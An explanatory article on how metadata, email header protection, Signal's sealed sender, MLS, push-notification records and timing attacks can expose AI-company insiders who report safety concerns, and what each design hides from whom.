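# Protecting insider safety reports at AI developers from metadata analysis

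## Who might identify an insider, and from what records

People who work at companies building advanced AI systems sometimes conclude that a model is unsafe, or that their employer has cut safety testing too far, and decide to report it. These insiders may be current or former employees or contractors, and the recipient of a report may be a regulator, an internal hotline, an outside safety group or a journalist. Encryption, which now comes free with ordinary phones, can keep the words of the report secret from nearly everyone except the insider and the recipient, but it does much less to hide that they were in contact.

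The fact that an insider contacted someone is metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as the sender, recipient, time, size and originating network address. Metadata is often enough to identify an insider. If a company learns that one of its engineers wrote to a regulator an hour after a meeting about a failed safety test, it can probably guess the subject without reading the message. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet standards, defines traffic analysis as inference from the presence, amount, direction, timing and size of data flows, even when they are encrypted.

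### What one encrypted message leaves behind

Suppose an insider messages an official at a regulator on Signal, an app with end-to-end encryption, which means only the two people's devices can decrypt the text. The insider's phone is on the office Wi-Fi.

The phone holds the message in readable form, along with the contact's name and the time. Deleting the app does not always remove all of this. According to 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect's Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database*, FBI examiners recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app was deleted, because the phone had stored their text with its notifications. For an insider, the incoming messages would be the regulator's replies. In April 2026 Apple fixed a fault that could leave notifications on a device after their deletion, and *Apple Patches Exploited Notification Flaw* (Ullrich,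 2026) connects the fix with the FBI case. The examiners needed physical access to the phone and specialised software, so this trace matters mostly if someone can seize the device or already owns it.

To send the message, the phone ordinarily looks up the address of Signal's servers through a name server and then opens an encrypted connection to them. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi can record the minute at which this phone contacted Signal and roughly how much data went each way. The regulator does not appear in that record because the data go to Signal, which passes them on. If the insider had filled in a form on the regulator's website instead, the name lookup would ordinarily have identified the regulator.

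Signal's server must be able to identify the recipient's account at least until it delivers the message. But a service can keep much less than it handles. Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena that covered 37 phone numbers and sought only the times when each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account. Signal had no data for the relevant period on another 24, and handed over what it had on the remaining six.

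Receiving a report creates records that the insider does not control. A message reaches the official's phone with the time and whatever name or number the insider's account displays, and a conscientious official will copy the message into a case file. If the report comes through a website, the web server commonly logs the visitor's network address unless the operator has turned that off.

### Five observers

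Insiders most often fear that their employer will identify them. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists being tracked down through the employer's internal surveillance among the reasons tech workers keep quiet. One AI insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. The fear has some basis in other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, reviewed thirty cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57 to 67% of them and that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43%. They drew the cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, so the rates may not apply to lesser-known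 ones.

An employer runs the office network, owns the work laptop and stores the internal chat and email. It also keeps access logs, which record who opened, searched, copied or printed which file, and when. AI developers have good reasons to keep these logs, because unreleased models and research are worth stealing, but a log that can expose a thief also lists an insider's downloads. An employer can also start from a news story and search its records for people who could have known the leaked facts. *Anonymous Sources*, a case collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, includes a February 2026 account, from a single anonymous source, of OpenAI's security team doing this with a custom version of ChatGPT. The team reportedly gave the tool news articles, which it matched against internal Slack messages, email and documents. Insiders accused of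 leaking can lose their jobs. In October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed news of dismissals over alleged disclosures to an outside safety group. The three answered the allegations in a public letter, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

When an insider sends a message from a personal phone over a mobile connection, the employer normally cannot see the traffic, but the mobile carrier can. The carrier, like an internet provider at home, sees which servers a subscriber contacts, when, and how much data moves, and it usually knows the subscriber's name and billing address. It does not know which subscribers have read an alarming test report. On an office network, the employer is the network operator, so it can have both kinds of information.

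The messaging service has records of accounts, not of files or buildings, and some services keep more than others. Signal keeps close to the minimum, as its answer to the grand jury showed. WhatsApp also encrypts message text, but *The New York Times* warned potential sources that it keeps the phone numbers of the people messaging and the times of their messages. The warning appears in *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a short paper by Cambridge computer scientists on why whistleblowers get caught.

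A government or litigant with legal powers may have no records of its own but can demand them from others. Signal's *Government Requests* lists demands dating back to 2016, the latest published in November 2026. Companies that keep more data can disclose more. Reddit disclosed user data in 82% of the law enforcement requests it received in the first half of 2025, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. The article also describes hundreds of subpoenas from the US Department of Homeland Security to technology companies, many aimed at critics of immigration enforcement. A table of such demands kept by the digital rights group EFF shows that the government withdrew several after they were challenged, then used grand jury subpoenas to pursue at least two of the same users. Targets may not learn of a demand in time to object. The order that came with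 the subpoena to Signal barred the company from mentioning it for a year.

None of those cases involved an AI insider, though litigation has come closer to doing so. In autumn 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed more than seven nonprofits. According to AIWI, it demanded, among other things, their communications about Elon Musk and their deliberations over SB 53, a California AI safety law. An insider might take a concern to a nonprofit of this kind, and a broad enough demand for its correspondence could include the insider's message.

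The last observer is anyone who reads a published account. Journalists describe their sources so that readers will believe them, but those descriptions can also help identify the sources. When the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, it cited eight people familiar with the process, including a tester of the o3 model. Those details may suggest a short list of names to a colleague, and the employer can compare the article with its own logs.

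### The employer and the global eavesdropper

Much of the cryptographic research on anonymous communication addresses a different adversary. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) presents AdLeaks, a design meant to conceal that a whistleblower exists at all. Its assumed adversary can see the whole network and obtain records of most communications, but does not control the devices people write on. *Echomix* (2025) presents a system meant to withstand a stronger adversary, one who watches the entire internet, has compromised parts of the network and some of the user's contacts, and owns a quantum computer.

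An AI developer's position is roughly the reverse of those assumptions. It sees little traffic beyond that of its own offices, but it may control the endpoint, the phone or computer on which the insider writes. It also wrote the documents, stores them, and knows who was in the meeting. A messaging system could fully meet the Echomix standard without protecting an insider from being identified through a file server's log.

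Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues make a similar point about whistleblowing in general. They write that the usual adversary is a medium-sized business or a public body such as a hospital, and that the whistleblower is not an expert in anonymity. AI developers fit this description only in part. They see as little of the network as a hospital does, but they employ far better engineers and, as the ChatGPT episode suggests, can search their own records with tools that a hospital in 2020 did not have.

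### Where reports go

The route a report takes determines which of these observers are relevant. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists managers, board members, and legal, compliance and human resources staff among the possible recipients. It also lists an independent third party, which might run a hotline for the company, and direct disclosure to a public authority. An intermediary such as AIWI can advise the insider before the report goes further. An outside safety group can assess the technical claim, and a journalist can publish it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the recipient is only one of several factors that determine whether the law protects a disclosure.

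Most public knowledge of AI insiders comes from the last of these routes. AIWI followed thirty anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and published summaries of the sixteen that bore on AI safety. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI selected these cases because they were anonymous, so they cannot show what share of insiders conceal their names. Comparing them with AIWI's six named cases, which date from 2018 to 2024, does not show this either, because AIWI chose both groups from a pool of more than seventy and plans to add more. The anonymous group is also loosely defined, since a few entries rest partly on named people and others on government officials who never worked for a developer.

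In most of the sixteen cases, the information became public mainly through the press, in outlets such as Reuters, the *Financial Times* and *The Washington Post*. The number of sources per case ranged from one to more than thirty. After Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation, Meta revised the policy, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. French police raided xAI's offices days after former employees described its handling of sexual images to *The Washington Post*, but criminal investigations were already under way, so the article may not have prompted the raid. AIWI worked from public material and did not ask the companies for their side.

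AIWI does not report, for any of the sixteen, whether the employer later worked out who had talked. In Beri and Baker's older sample, only four of thirty people sought anonymity and two of them lost it, but four people are too few to estimate a rate.

Four of the six insiders in the named cases had raised the matter inside the company before going outside. That is often the responsible order, but it means the employer may already have a written record of who complained about the same thing when a story appears.

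### The anonymity set

The standard way to describe how well someone is hidden starts with their anonymity set. Cooper and colleagues define this as a set of people with the same attributes, whom a particular observer therefore cannot tell apart. An insider's anonymity set is everyone who could have sent the report, given what the investigator knows.

The same insider has a different anonymity set for each of the five observers. To a mobile carrier, the author of a Signal message to a regulator is one of a very large number of subscribers who used Signal that day. To the employer, which may know nothing about the message but recognises the test result in the regulator's questions, the author is one of perhaps thirty people who had seen that result. Stronger encryption would not enlarge either group, and access logs can shrink the employer's further.

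Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues looked through case studies from Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, and found that in most of them only a few people, sometimes just one, had known the facts. They concluded that anonymity technology would not help much in such cases.

They then reviewed the guides that news organisations publish for potential sources. These listed channels and described what makes a good tip, but none appeared to help readers work out their anonymity set or how to enlarge it. They examined one guide closely, the *New York Times* page as it stood by 2020, and newspapers may have improved theirs since. The page offered WhatsApp, Signal, post and encrypted email, and mentioned metadata without explaining it. They would have liked it to warn that if only six people have access to a document, and the other five never use Signal, then using Signal may be unwise.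 In their view, Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits, has the same drawback, because an observer on the local network may notice that someone is using it.

Intermediaries have become more explicit in their advice about devices. When GIJN tested Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports insiders in technology and government, it found that the service repeatedly tells visitors never to use a work device. Following that advice addresses one source of the employer's records but doesn't change how many people knew the information. Psst.org can also hold one person's information until a colleague deposits something similar, so that a disclosure need not rest on what a single employee knew. The service made at least one such match in its first year.

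The Cambridge paper also models whistleblowing as a game. An insider decides whether to approach a journalist, who believes the insider with probability *w*. If the journalist publishes, the employer's side decides whether to spend the resources needed to identify the source, and a regulator may or may not be strong enough to protect the insider. The insider goes ahead only if (1 − *w*)*a* + *wE* is greater than zero, where *a* is the payoff from not being believed and *E* is the expected payoff once the employer and the regulator have acted. The paper assigns no numbers to the payoffs, so the model can't be used to predict what will happen in a given case, but it does show that anonymity tools mainly affect the resources the employer needs to identify the source.

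It also points out that the insider has to prove inside knowledge to raise *w*, for example with a staff pass or a document that few people hold. Better tools do not remove the difficulty this creates, because proof is more convincing when fewer people could have produced it, and that also makes the sender's anonymity set smaller.

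## What encrypted message headers hide, and from whom

The header of a message gives its sender, its recipient and whatever else software needs to process it. Header encryption encrypts some or all of those fields so that the companies carrying the message cannot read them. The term covers several different designs, so an insider who hears that a service encrypts its headers still needs to know which fields are encrypted and who could otherwise read them. Email programs can encrypt the subject line. One variant of Signal's protocol encrypts message counters, and a separate Signal feature, sealed sender, encrypts the sender's identity. A newer standard for group chats encrypts the field that shows which member wrote the message.

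Transport encryption, usually a protocol called TLS, protects the link between a phone and a server, or between two mail servers. A mobile carrier watching a TLS connection to Signal cannot read any message header, whether or not the app has encrypted it separately. But the server removes the TLS encryption when the data arrives. Header encryption therefore mostly adds protection against the people who run the servers, and against anyone who can compel or hack them, though the operators still need enough of the header to deliver the message.

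### Subject lines and addresses in email

Suppose an insider, Dana Reyes, emails a regulator's incident desk from a personal account and encrypts the message with S/MIME or OpenPGP, the two common systems for end-to-end email encryption. Most programs that support these systems encrypt only the body, so every mail server on the way can read a subject line such as "Containment test failed".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a remedy in August 2025 as RFC 9788, *Header Protection for Cryptographically Protected Email* (Gillmor, Hoeneisen and Melnikov). A program that follows the standard copies all the header fields it knows about into the encrypted part of the message. It then decides what to leave on the outside by applying a function, called the header confidentiality policy, to each field. The function takes the field's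 name and value and returns either the value to show outside or nothing, in which case the program removes the field from the outside.

The standard defines three policies, one of which hides nothing. The other two are "baseline", the recommended default, and "shy", which hides a little more. Applied to Dana's email, they give this result:

| Part of the message | What Dana's program writes | Visible under baseline | Visible under shy |
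|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Containment test failed | `[...]` | `[...]` |
| Keywords | safety, urgent | nothing | nothing |
| From | Dana Reyes, `dana@mail.example` | name and address | address only |
| To | AI Incident Desk, `reports@regulator.example` | name and address | address only |
| Date | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 18:42:10, Pacific time | date, time and time zone | the same moment in universal time |
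| Message-ID | a unique string | the same string | the same string |
| Received | nothing; mail servers add these lines in transit | route and times | route and times |
| Delivery envelope | both addresses | both addresses | both addresses |

The envelope in the last row is separate from the header. When Dana's mail provider connects to the regulator's mail server, it first sends the envelope, which contains an address for error reports and an address for delivery, and then sends the message with its From and To lines. Dana's provider needs the regulator's domain to find the right server, and that server needs the rest of the address to find the mailbox. A program could therefore hide the To line and the email might still arrive, but if it encrypted the envelope's delivery address, the servers could not deliver the message. Gillmor and colleagues mention a more ambitious policy that removes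 the To and Cc lines and relies on the envelope, but warn that it may cause delivery problems. Even if it worked, the servers handling the envelope would still have the recipient's address.

The sender's address stays visible for other reasons. Many mail systems filter spam by the reputation of the domain in the From line. Receiving programs also tend to rely on their server to check that address, so a program that displayed a different, encrypted one could help an impostor. The standard therefore recommends keeping the visible and encrypted addresses the same, though it leaves room for a later standard on legitimate sender hiding. A policy could in principle replace "dana" with something generic, but the domain would remain, and if Dana is the only user of a personal domain, it would effectively identify Dana.

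Gillmor and colleagues acknowledge that their policies "still leak a significant amount of metadata", mainly because mail systems tend to reject messages that lack the usual fields. They also list leaks that no policy on the sender's side can stop. A policy might round the Date field to the nearest hour, but mail servers add Received lines that can carry a more exact time. The encrypted body also usually contains hints about which keys can open it, and these point to the recipient.

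Encrypting the headers does not hide them from the recipient. Some email programs add a header naming the program and operating system, or build the Message-ID partly from the computer's name. Dana may never have seen either field. If Dana used a work laptop, its name could end up in the regulator's case file, and a later disclosure order might cover it. The standard makes the sender's email program responsible for leaving out anything the recipient should not have.

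It is too early to rely on the standard. In the review history of the IETF's *Header Protection for Cryptographically Protected E-mail* (2025), a reviewer noted that it had no implementations and asked whether the fixed `[...]` would make protected mail easy to spot. This concern resembles the earlier warning about Signal and Tor.

Dana's choice of account matters more than the choice of policy. On a personal account, header protection hides the subject line from Dana's mail provider and the regulator's. The employer runs the first mail server for a work account, and that server will log the address `reports@regulator.example` under every policy in the table.

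### Counters and keys in the Double Ratchet

Signal encrypts messages using the Double Ratchet, which gives every message its own key and keeps mixing in fresh key material, so that someone who steals one key can read only a little. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) is the current specification. Each message carries a small header that keeps the two phones synchronized. The header contains the sender's current "ratchet" public key, the number *N* of the message in the current run, and the length *PN* of the previous run. It contains no name, phone number or network address.

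An eavesdropper can still use these values to link messages. Suppose Dana sends three Signal messages before the official answers. All three carry the same ratchet key, with *N* equal to 0, 1 and 2. When the official's reply arrives, Dana's phone generates a new key pair, so Dana's fourth message carries a new ratchet key, *N* = 0 and *PN* = 3. An eavesdropper who had collected these messages without any names attached could group the first three by their shared key and put them in order. From the fourth, the eavesdropper could learn that its sender had sent three messages under the previous key.

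The specification includes a variant that encrypts this header. For each direction, each phone holds one header key for the current run and another for the next. Dana's phone encrypts the three values with its current sending key. The official's phone tries its current receiving key, then the next one, and also any old keys it has kept for late messages. If the next key works, a new run has begun, so the phone generates a new ratchet key pair and derives further header keys. Encrypting the header prevents an eavesdropper from telling which messages belong to the same conversation or what order they came in.

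The variant is designed to do only that. The official's phone must still work out which conversation a message belongs to before trying any keys, and Perrin and colleagues leave that problem to the app's developers. The variant also doesn't hide the address a server uses to deliver the message or the time the message passes through.

It is unclear how widely header encryption has been used. In a mailing-list post, *Signal Double Ratchet (Axolotl Protocol) with header encryption*, Lotz (2016) observed that Signal's official Java library seemed to implement only the version without header encryption, while Pond, an experimental messaging system, used the encrypted one. The post is old, but the 2025 specification also raises doubt. It adds the Triple Ratchet, which runs the Double Ratchet alongside a second ratchet that can withstand quantum computers and combines the keys from both. As published,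 the Triple Ratchet sends both ratchets' headers unencrypted.

This matters less for Signal users than it might seem. Sealed sender encrypts the whole ratchet message, including its counters, in another layer that Signal's server cannot decrypt. If a message is sent without sealed sender, the server can read the counters, but it can also see which accounts sent and received the message, which reveals far more.

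### How sealed sender works

Signal announced sealed sender in October 2018. *Technology preview* (jlund, 2018), on the company's blog, compared it to mailing a letter with no return address, since the service needs to know where to deliver a message but not who sent it. Until then, a phone always logged in to Signal's server before sending a message. The login prevented impersonation and let Signal limit how many messages one account could send. To remove the login, Signal had to replace both functions.

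A sender certificate replaces the identity check. Dana's phone periodically logs in to Signal and fetches a short-lived certificate, which in the 2018 design contained Dana's phone number, public identity key and an expiry time. When Dana sends a message, the phone puts the certificate inside the encrypted part, where only the recipient can read it. Signal's server can observe the fetch, but phones fetch certificates routinely, so this does not show whether Dana wrote to anyone.

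Signal replaces the sending limit with a delivery token, a 96-bit value that the recipient's phone derives from its profile key and registers with Signal. The profile key encrypts a user's name and picture, and Signal shares it only with the user's contacts and people the user has approved. To send the official a sealed message, a person must present the official's token. Everyone who has the official's key derives the same token, so presenting it shows that the sender is one of them without showing which.

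The encryption itself has two layers. Let the official's long-term key pair be *r* (private) and *R* (public), and Dana's be *s* and *S*. Dana's phone also generates a one-time pair, *e* and *E*. The design relies on Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties reach the same secret by each combining their own private key with the other's public key:

1. Dana's phone combines *e* with *R* to obtain a first secret, and uses it to encrypt *S*, Dana's public key.
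2. It combines *s* with *R* to obtain a second secret, ties this to the output of step 1, and uses the result to encrypt the certificate together with the ordinary Signal message.
3. Without logging in, it gives the package to Signal's server along with the official's delivery token.
4. The official's phone combines *r* with *E*, which yields the first secret, and so recovers *S*. Combining *r* with *S* yields the second secret, which opens the rest. The phone then checks that *S* matches the key in the certificate.

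Signal's server has none of the three private keys, so it cannot perform step 4 or read who sent the message. It still has the official's account and the package's source network address, arrival time and size. jlund acknowledged in 2018 that network addresses and timing attacks remained open problems, and researchers have since shown that delivery receipts can reveal the sender over a back-and-forth conversation.

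An insider who has never been in touch with a regulator does not have the official's profile key and so cannot derive the delivery token. Under the default settings of the 2018 design, Dana's first message would therefore be sent unsealed, with Dana's phone logged in, and only later ones would be sealed. The official can prevent this by turning on an option to accept sealed messages from anyone, though this also lets in more spam. A regulator or safety group that publishes a Signal number for tips has good reason to turn it on. Dana cannot change the official's settings, but can turn on an icon in Signal that marks which messages were sent sealed.

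Sealed sender also doesn't make Dana anonymous to the official, whose phone has to recover the sender's identity before it can open the message. The feature hides the sender only from the company that relays the message.

Sealed sender has weaker assurance than Signal's message encryption. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs about libsignal, the code that implements Signal's protocol. They cover the setup and key changes of a one-to-one chat, against an attacker who controls both the network and the servers. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net community, 2026), the work leaves out group chats and sealed sender. Dana therefore has a proof, subject to its assumptions, that Signal's servers cannot read the report, but no comparable proof that sealed sender hides Dana's name.

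### Sender data in group chats

An insider may talk to several people at once, such as a lawyer and an adviser at a support organisation. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), the standard for encrypted groups that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9420, has its own form of header encryption.

Members of an MLS group share a set of secrets, which they replace whenever someone joins, leaves or updates a key. The standard calls each period between replacements an epoch. An encrypted MLS message includes an unencrypted group identifier, the epoch number, and a label showing whether the message is ordinary chat or a change to the group. A separate encrypted field, the sender data, holds the sender's position in the member list and a counter that tells recipients which of the sender's keys to use. It also holds four random bytes, which guard against a device accidentally using the same key material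 twice.

After encrypting the message, the sender's device encrypts the sender data with a key that it derives from a secret all members hold for that epoch and a sample of the encrypted message. The sample makes the key different for each message. A recipient decrypts the sender data first, to learn who wrote the message and which key they used, and then decrypts the message.

Since every member holds the epoch's secret, the sender data is hidden only from outsiders, chiefly the server that relays the group's messages. How well this protects the writer's identity depends on the app. MLS does not specify how a device connects to the server, and if an app makes users log in before posting, the server can identify the writer from the login even when the message hides the sender. MLS also allows an app to send changes to the group in a signed but unencrypted form, which leaves the sender's position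 readable.

How much it helps to hide the writer from the server also depends on the size of the group. The anonymity set can be as large as five hundred in a group of five hundred, but it is only three in a group made up of Dana, a whistleblower lawyer and an adviser. If the server can list the members of that small group, hiding the writer hardly matters, because the list already shows that Dana is in contact with a whistleblower lawyer, which is what Dana most wants to conceal.

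### What Signal has handed over

Signal's responses to legal demands are the best available evidence of how little a service can reveal when it stores little data. The first response it published was to a 2016 request from a federal grand jury in Virginia for information about two users. Signal explained that it could produce only the date and time a user registered and the date the user last connected. In October 2021, a federal prosecutor asked for one user's name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records. According to The Intercept (2024), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied two weeks later with two dates.

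Prosecutors appear to have adjusted their requests. The subpoena for 37 phone numbers, which Signal published in March 2026, asked only for those two items. Another subpoena from the same court followed in October, naming four numbers and giving Signal three days to answer. Its standard instructions asked for images of cheques and deposit slips, so Signal thought they had been written for banks. Three of the numbers had no account. The anoni.net community reports that, for the fourth, the ACLU supplied the time the account was created and the date it last connected. The prosecutors had also wanted the time of that connection, but Signal doesn't keep it.

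The October subpoena carried no gag order, so Signal could publish it within a month. But in an earlier case, Signal received a gag order that was extended four times.

For an insider, the form of these requests matters as much as the answers. Each request detailed here began with phone numbers, so the investigators already had someone in mind. An employer or prosecutor would most like to ask the reverse, such as which accounts wrote to a particular official in the first week of November. If Signal keeps only what its answers indicate, it has no record from which to answer that question.

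Two dates can still help someone who has a list of suspects. Suppose a prosecutor investigating a leak obtains the phone numbers of thirty employees who had seen a test result, and asks Signal for its records on all thirty. The response would show which of them have accounts. An account created the evening after the failed test would give the prosecutor a lead, though a weak one, because people install Signal for many reasons. Dana would be less exposed with an account opened years earlier to talk to family.

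The published answers cover what Signal stores, but someone who broke into its servers, or obtained an order to change them, might begin recording what passes through. Sealed sender is useful mainly in that situation. For a sealed message, a server that logged everything would collect the official's account, Dana's network address and the time, but not Dana's account.

### Push notifications at Apple and Google

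When a Signal message arrives for the official, Signal's server normally sends Apple or Google a request to wake the official's phone, because phones save battery by not keeping a separate connection open for every app. The phone obtains a push token, which works as an address for one app on one device, and the app gives this token to Signal's server for use in these requests. Apple or Google can match the token to a device and usually to a customer's account.

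In the spring of 2022, the office of US Senator Ron Wyden received a tip that foreign governments were demanding push notification records from Apple and Google. Wyden's staff spent a year investigating, and the companies told them that the government restricted what they could disclose. Wyden (2023) then wrote to the attorney general, asking the Justice Department to let the companies inform their customers. According to the letter, the records show which app received a notification, when, and the phone and Apple or Google account it was meant for. They sometimes also include unencrypted content, which can include the text shown on the screen.

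404 Media found a court record in which the US government also sought push notification data, to identify a target's specific device. Its *Apple Gave Governments Data on Thousands of Push Notifications* later quantified such requests using Apple's own figures. They came from countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel. One Israeli request covered nearly 700 notifications, but Apple provided no data in response.

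Signal's notifications leave out the message and the sender's name. They only wake the phone, which then fetches the message from Signal and decrypts it. (The text that the FBI recovered from a defendant's iPhone came from the phone's storage, after decryption.) Apple's record of the official's reply to Dana would therefore list only Signal, a time, Dana's phone and Dana's Apple account. On a phone that receives forty Signal messages a day, that record reveals very little by itself.

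A push record gives away more if Dana has tried to be anonymous. Suppose Dana opens a Signal account with a phone number bought for the purpose, so that neither the official nor Signal has Dana's name. The phone is still linked to an Apple account with Dana's name and payment card. A source quoted in *Spying through Push Notifications* (Schneier, 2023) said governments sought push records partly to tie anonymous users of messaging apps to particular Apple or Google accounts. Header encryption doesn't prevent this, because the notification travels outside the encrypted message and Apple or Google needs the address on it.

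### The designs against the five observers

When Dana writes from a work account, the employer provides the mail service, and header protection hides the subject line from it. If Dana's phone is on the office Wi-Fi, the employer operates the network, but header protection adds nothing there because TLS already hides every header. On a work laptop, monitoring software may capture the message before it is encrypted.

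The employer's most useful records, however, are file access logs, which message encryption does not affect. Suppose the log shows that Dana opened and printed a test report on Tuesday, and on Friday the regulator writes to the company quoting a figure from it. The company can list everyone who opened the file that week, and Dana will be on the list whether the information reached the regulator by sealed-sender Signal message, ordinary email or post.

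In the table below, each row assumes that the design works as its specification describes and that TLS protects the connections.

| Design | Employer | Carrier or internet provider | Messaging or mail service | Government or litigant | Reader of a published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email header protection (RFC 9788, baseline) | Hides the subject on a work mail server, but not the addresses. No effect on access logs. | Adds nothing to TLS, which leaves the mail server's address, times and sizes visible. | Hides the subject. Leaves both addresses, time and size. | Can demand addresses and times from a mail provider, and the full message from the recipient. | No effect |
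| Double Ratchet header encryption | No effect on access logs | Adds nothing to TLS. | Hides counters and ratchet keys. Leaves accounts, time and size. | Takes counters out of what a service could hand over. | No effect |
| Sealed sender | No effect on access logs. Office Wi-Fi still shows contact with Signal. | Adds nothing to TLS. Contact with Signal stays visible. | Hides the sender's account. Leaves the recipient, network address, time and size. | Has obtained two dates per account from Signal. Can seek push records from Apple or Google. | No effect |
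| MLS encrypted sender data | No effect on access logs | Adds nothing to TLS. | Hides which member wrote, unless a login shows it. Leaves the group, epoch, time and size. | Can demand whatever the service keeps about members and logins. | No effect |

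## How timing and volume link people in encrypted conversations

Even if someone forced Signal's server to log everything it relayed, the entry for a sealed message from Dana to the official would not name Dana. But a second or two later, the log would usually show a message going to Dana. This is a delivery receipt, which the official's phone sends automatically to tell Dana's phone that the first message arrived. Sealed sender hides who sent the receipt, but not that it went to Dana.

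A single coincidence like this means very little, because a busy server delivers messages to hundreds of other people in the same second. In a statistical disclosure attack, the attacker notes who receives a message just after the official does, repeats this for many of the official's messages, and looks for people who turn up more often than chance would explain.

### Counting who receives a message next

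Suppose a service has a million users, each with a 0.1% chance of receiving something in a given one-second window. In the second after Dana's first message reaches the official, about 1,000 strangers receive something too. The same is true after her second message, but the expected number of strangers who receive something in both windows is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one. For three windows it is 0.001, so Dana would almost certainly be the only person to match all three.

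Multiplying the chances like this assumes independence, meaning that receiving a message in one window doesn't change a stranger's chance of receiving one in the next. But someone in a lively group chat at 18:42 is probably still in it at 18:44, so three messages sent within a few minutes would leave more accidental matches than calculated. Users also differ in how many messages they receive. If a thousand of the million users have a 50% chance of receiving something in any window, about 125 of them will match all three.

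The attacker can correct for popularity by subtraction. For each target window, meaning a window just after the official receives a message, the attacker also picks a window of the same length at a random time. Each user gains a point for receiving something in the target window and loses one for receiving something in the random window. After *n* pairs of windows, the score of user *u* is

*S*(*u*) = [*T*₁(*u*) − *R*₁(*u*)] + [*T*₂(*u*) − *R*₂(*u*)] + … + [*Tₙ*(*u*) − *Rₙ*(*u*)]

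where *Tᵢ*(*u*) is 1 if the user received anything in the *i*-th target window and 0 otherwise, and *Rᵢ*(*u*) is the same for the *i*-th random window. If *t* is the user's chance of receiving something in a target window and *r* the chance in a random one, the expected score is *n*(*t* − *r*). For a stranger, *t* and *r* are equal, so the expected score is zero however popular the stranger is. For Dana, *t* is close to 1 and *r* is about 0.001, so the score rises by almost a point with every message.

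After three pairs, the attacker's table might include these rows:

| User | Target windows with a message | Random windows with a message | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Organiser of a large group chat | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stranger who matched once by chance | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three pairs may not be enough if there are many popular users. Someone with a 50% chance in every window has a 1 in 64 chance of a perfect score, so about sixteen of the thousand popular users would tie with Dana. After five pairs, about one would still tie with her, and after ten, almost certainly none would.

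### The attack on sealed sender

Researchers first developed these attacks in the early 2000s against mixes, which are servers that collect messages from many people, shuffle them and send them on. An observer can see who sends messages to a mix and who receives messages from it. Signal's server doesn't shuffle messages, and its sealed sender feature hides who sent each one, so these attacks don't seem to apply to Signal.

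*Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) showed that it does apply if people usually get a quick reply. The message to the official starts a window, and the reply to Dana falls inside it. Human replies would be quick enough only some of the time. But Signal phones also send delivery receipts, which produce the second check mark on the sender's screen, and users could not turn these off. Martiny and colleagues measured a median of 1.48 seconds between sending a message to an online phone and getting the receipt, and 90% of receipts arrived within 1.91 seconds.

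Signal pads every message to a multiple of 160 bytes before encrypting it, so the server can't easily tell a receipt from a short text by its size. The padding doesn't stop the attack, which counts messages of any kind.

The researchers had no access to Signal's traffic, so they simulated it. Their model had a million active users and 800 messages in each one-second window, or about 70 messages per user per day. Half the windows were target windows, in which the person writing to the target received a receipt. Of the remaining messages, a quarter repeated an earlier pairing of sender and receiver, a quarter replied to an earlier message, and half were between random users. The researchers ran each version 100 times and averaged the results.

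When only one person was writing to the target, the attack singled that person out within five messages. With six people, it took longer and depended more on luck. After 45 windows, one of the six could already rank first while another still ranked below a thousand strangers. In the worst case, the attack needed about 60 windows, only half of which followed a message to the target. Adding a thousand very popular users or changing the shape of the social network made little further difference.

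Martiny and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the attack's chance of success. With *m* users, the probability that Dana outranks every stranger after *n* pairs of windows is at least 1 − *m*/*cⁿ*, where *c* = exp((*t* − *r*)²/4). For a million users and *t* close to 1, a 99% guarantee requires about 74 pairs. For ten million users it requires about 83, so joining a more popular service helps Dana very little. Dana benefits much more if the official receives messages from many people. If six people write to the official equally often, Dana's receipts fall in only about one target window in six. Because the bound depends on the square of *t* − *r*, the guarantee then requires about 36 times as many pairs.

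The bound is much more cautious than the simulation because it has to hold for any mix of strangers. It also assumes that windows are independent, which is most reasonable over a short period of steady back-and-forth. The simulated traffic followed simple rules, and the researchers offer the results only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Real conversations come in bursts, so an attacker would probably need more than five messages, but nothing in the analysis suggests that the number is in the thousands for an official with few correspondents.

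The attack uses no network addresses, so it would still work if Dana reached Signal through Tor or a commercial VPN. (Tor has timing problems of its own.) Martiny and colleagues did not believe that Signal or anyone else was using the attack. They also did not advise people to leave Signal, since other messaging services did not try to hide who sent a message.

### Possible repairs and their costs

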